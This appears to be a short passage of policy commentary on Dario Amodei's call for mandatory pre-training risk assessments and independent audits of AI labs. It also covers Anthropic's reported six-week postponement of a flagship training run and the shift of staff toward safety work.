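On November 30 Dario Amodei called for federal legislation that would require risk assessments before each new training run, audits by the government or licensed organisations, and independent assessors with the same access as an employee. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes audits that focus on biological and cyber threats, loss of control and national security. Assessors with that access could easily check a compute share too, if the law required it.

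In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following. He acknowledged that smaller research projects would continue and make up for some of the delay. The announcement as reported gives no figure for how many of the chips reserved for the postponed training went to safety research, to customers or to those smaller projects.
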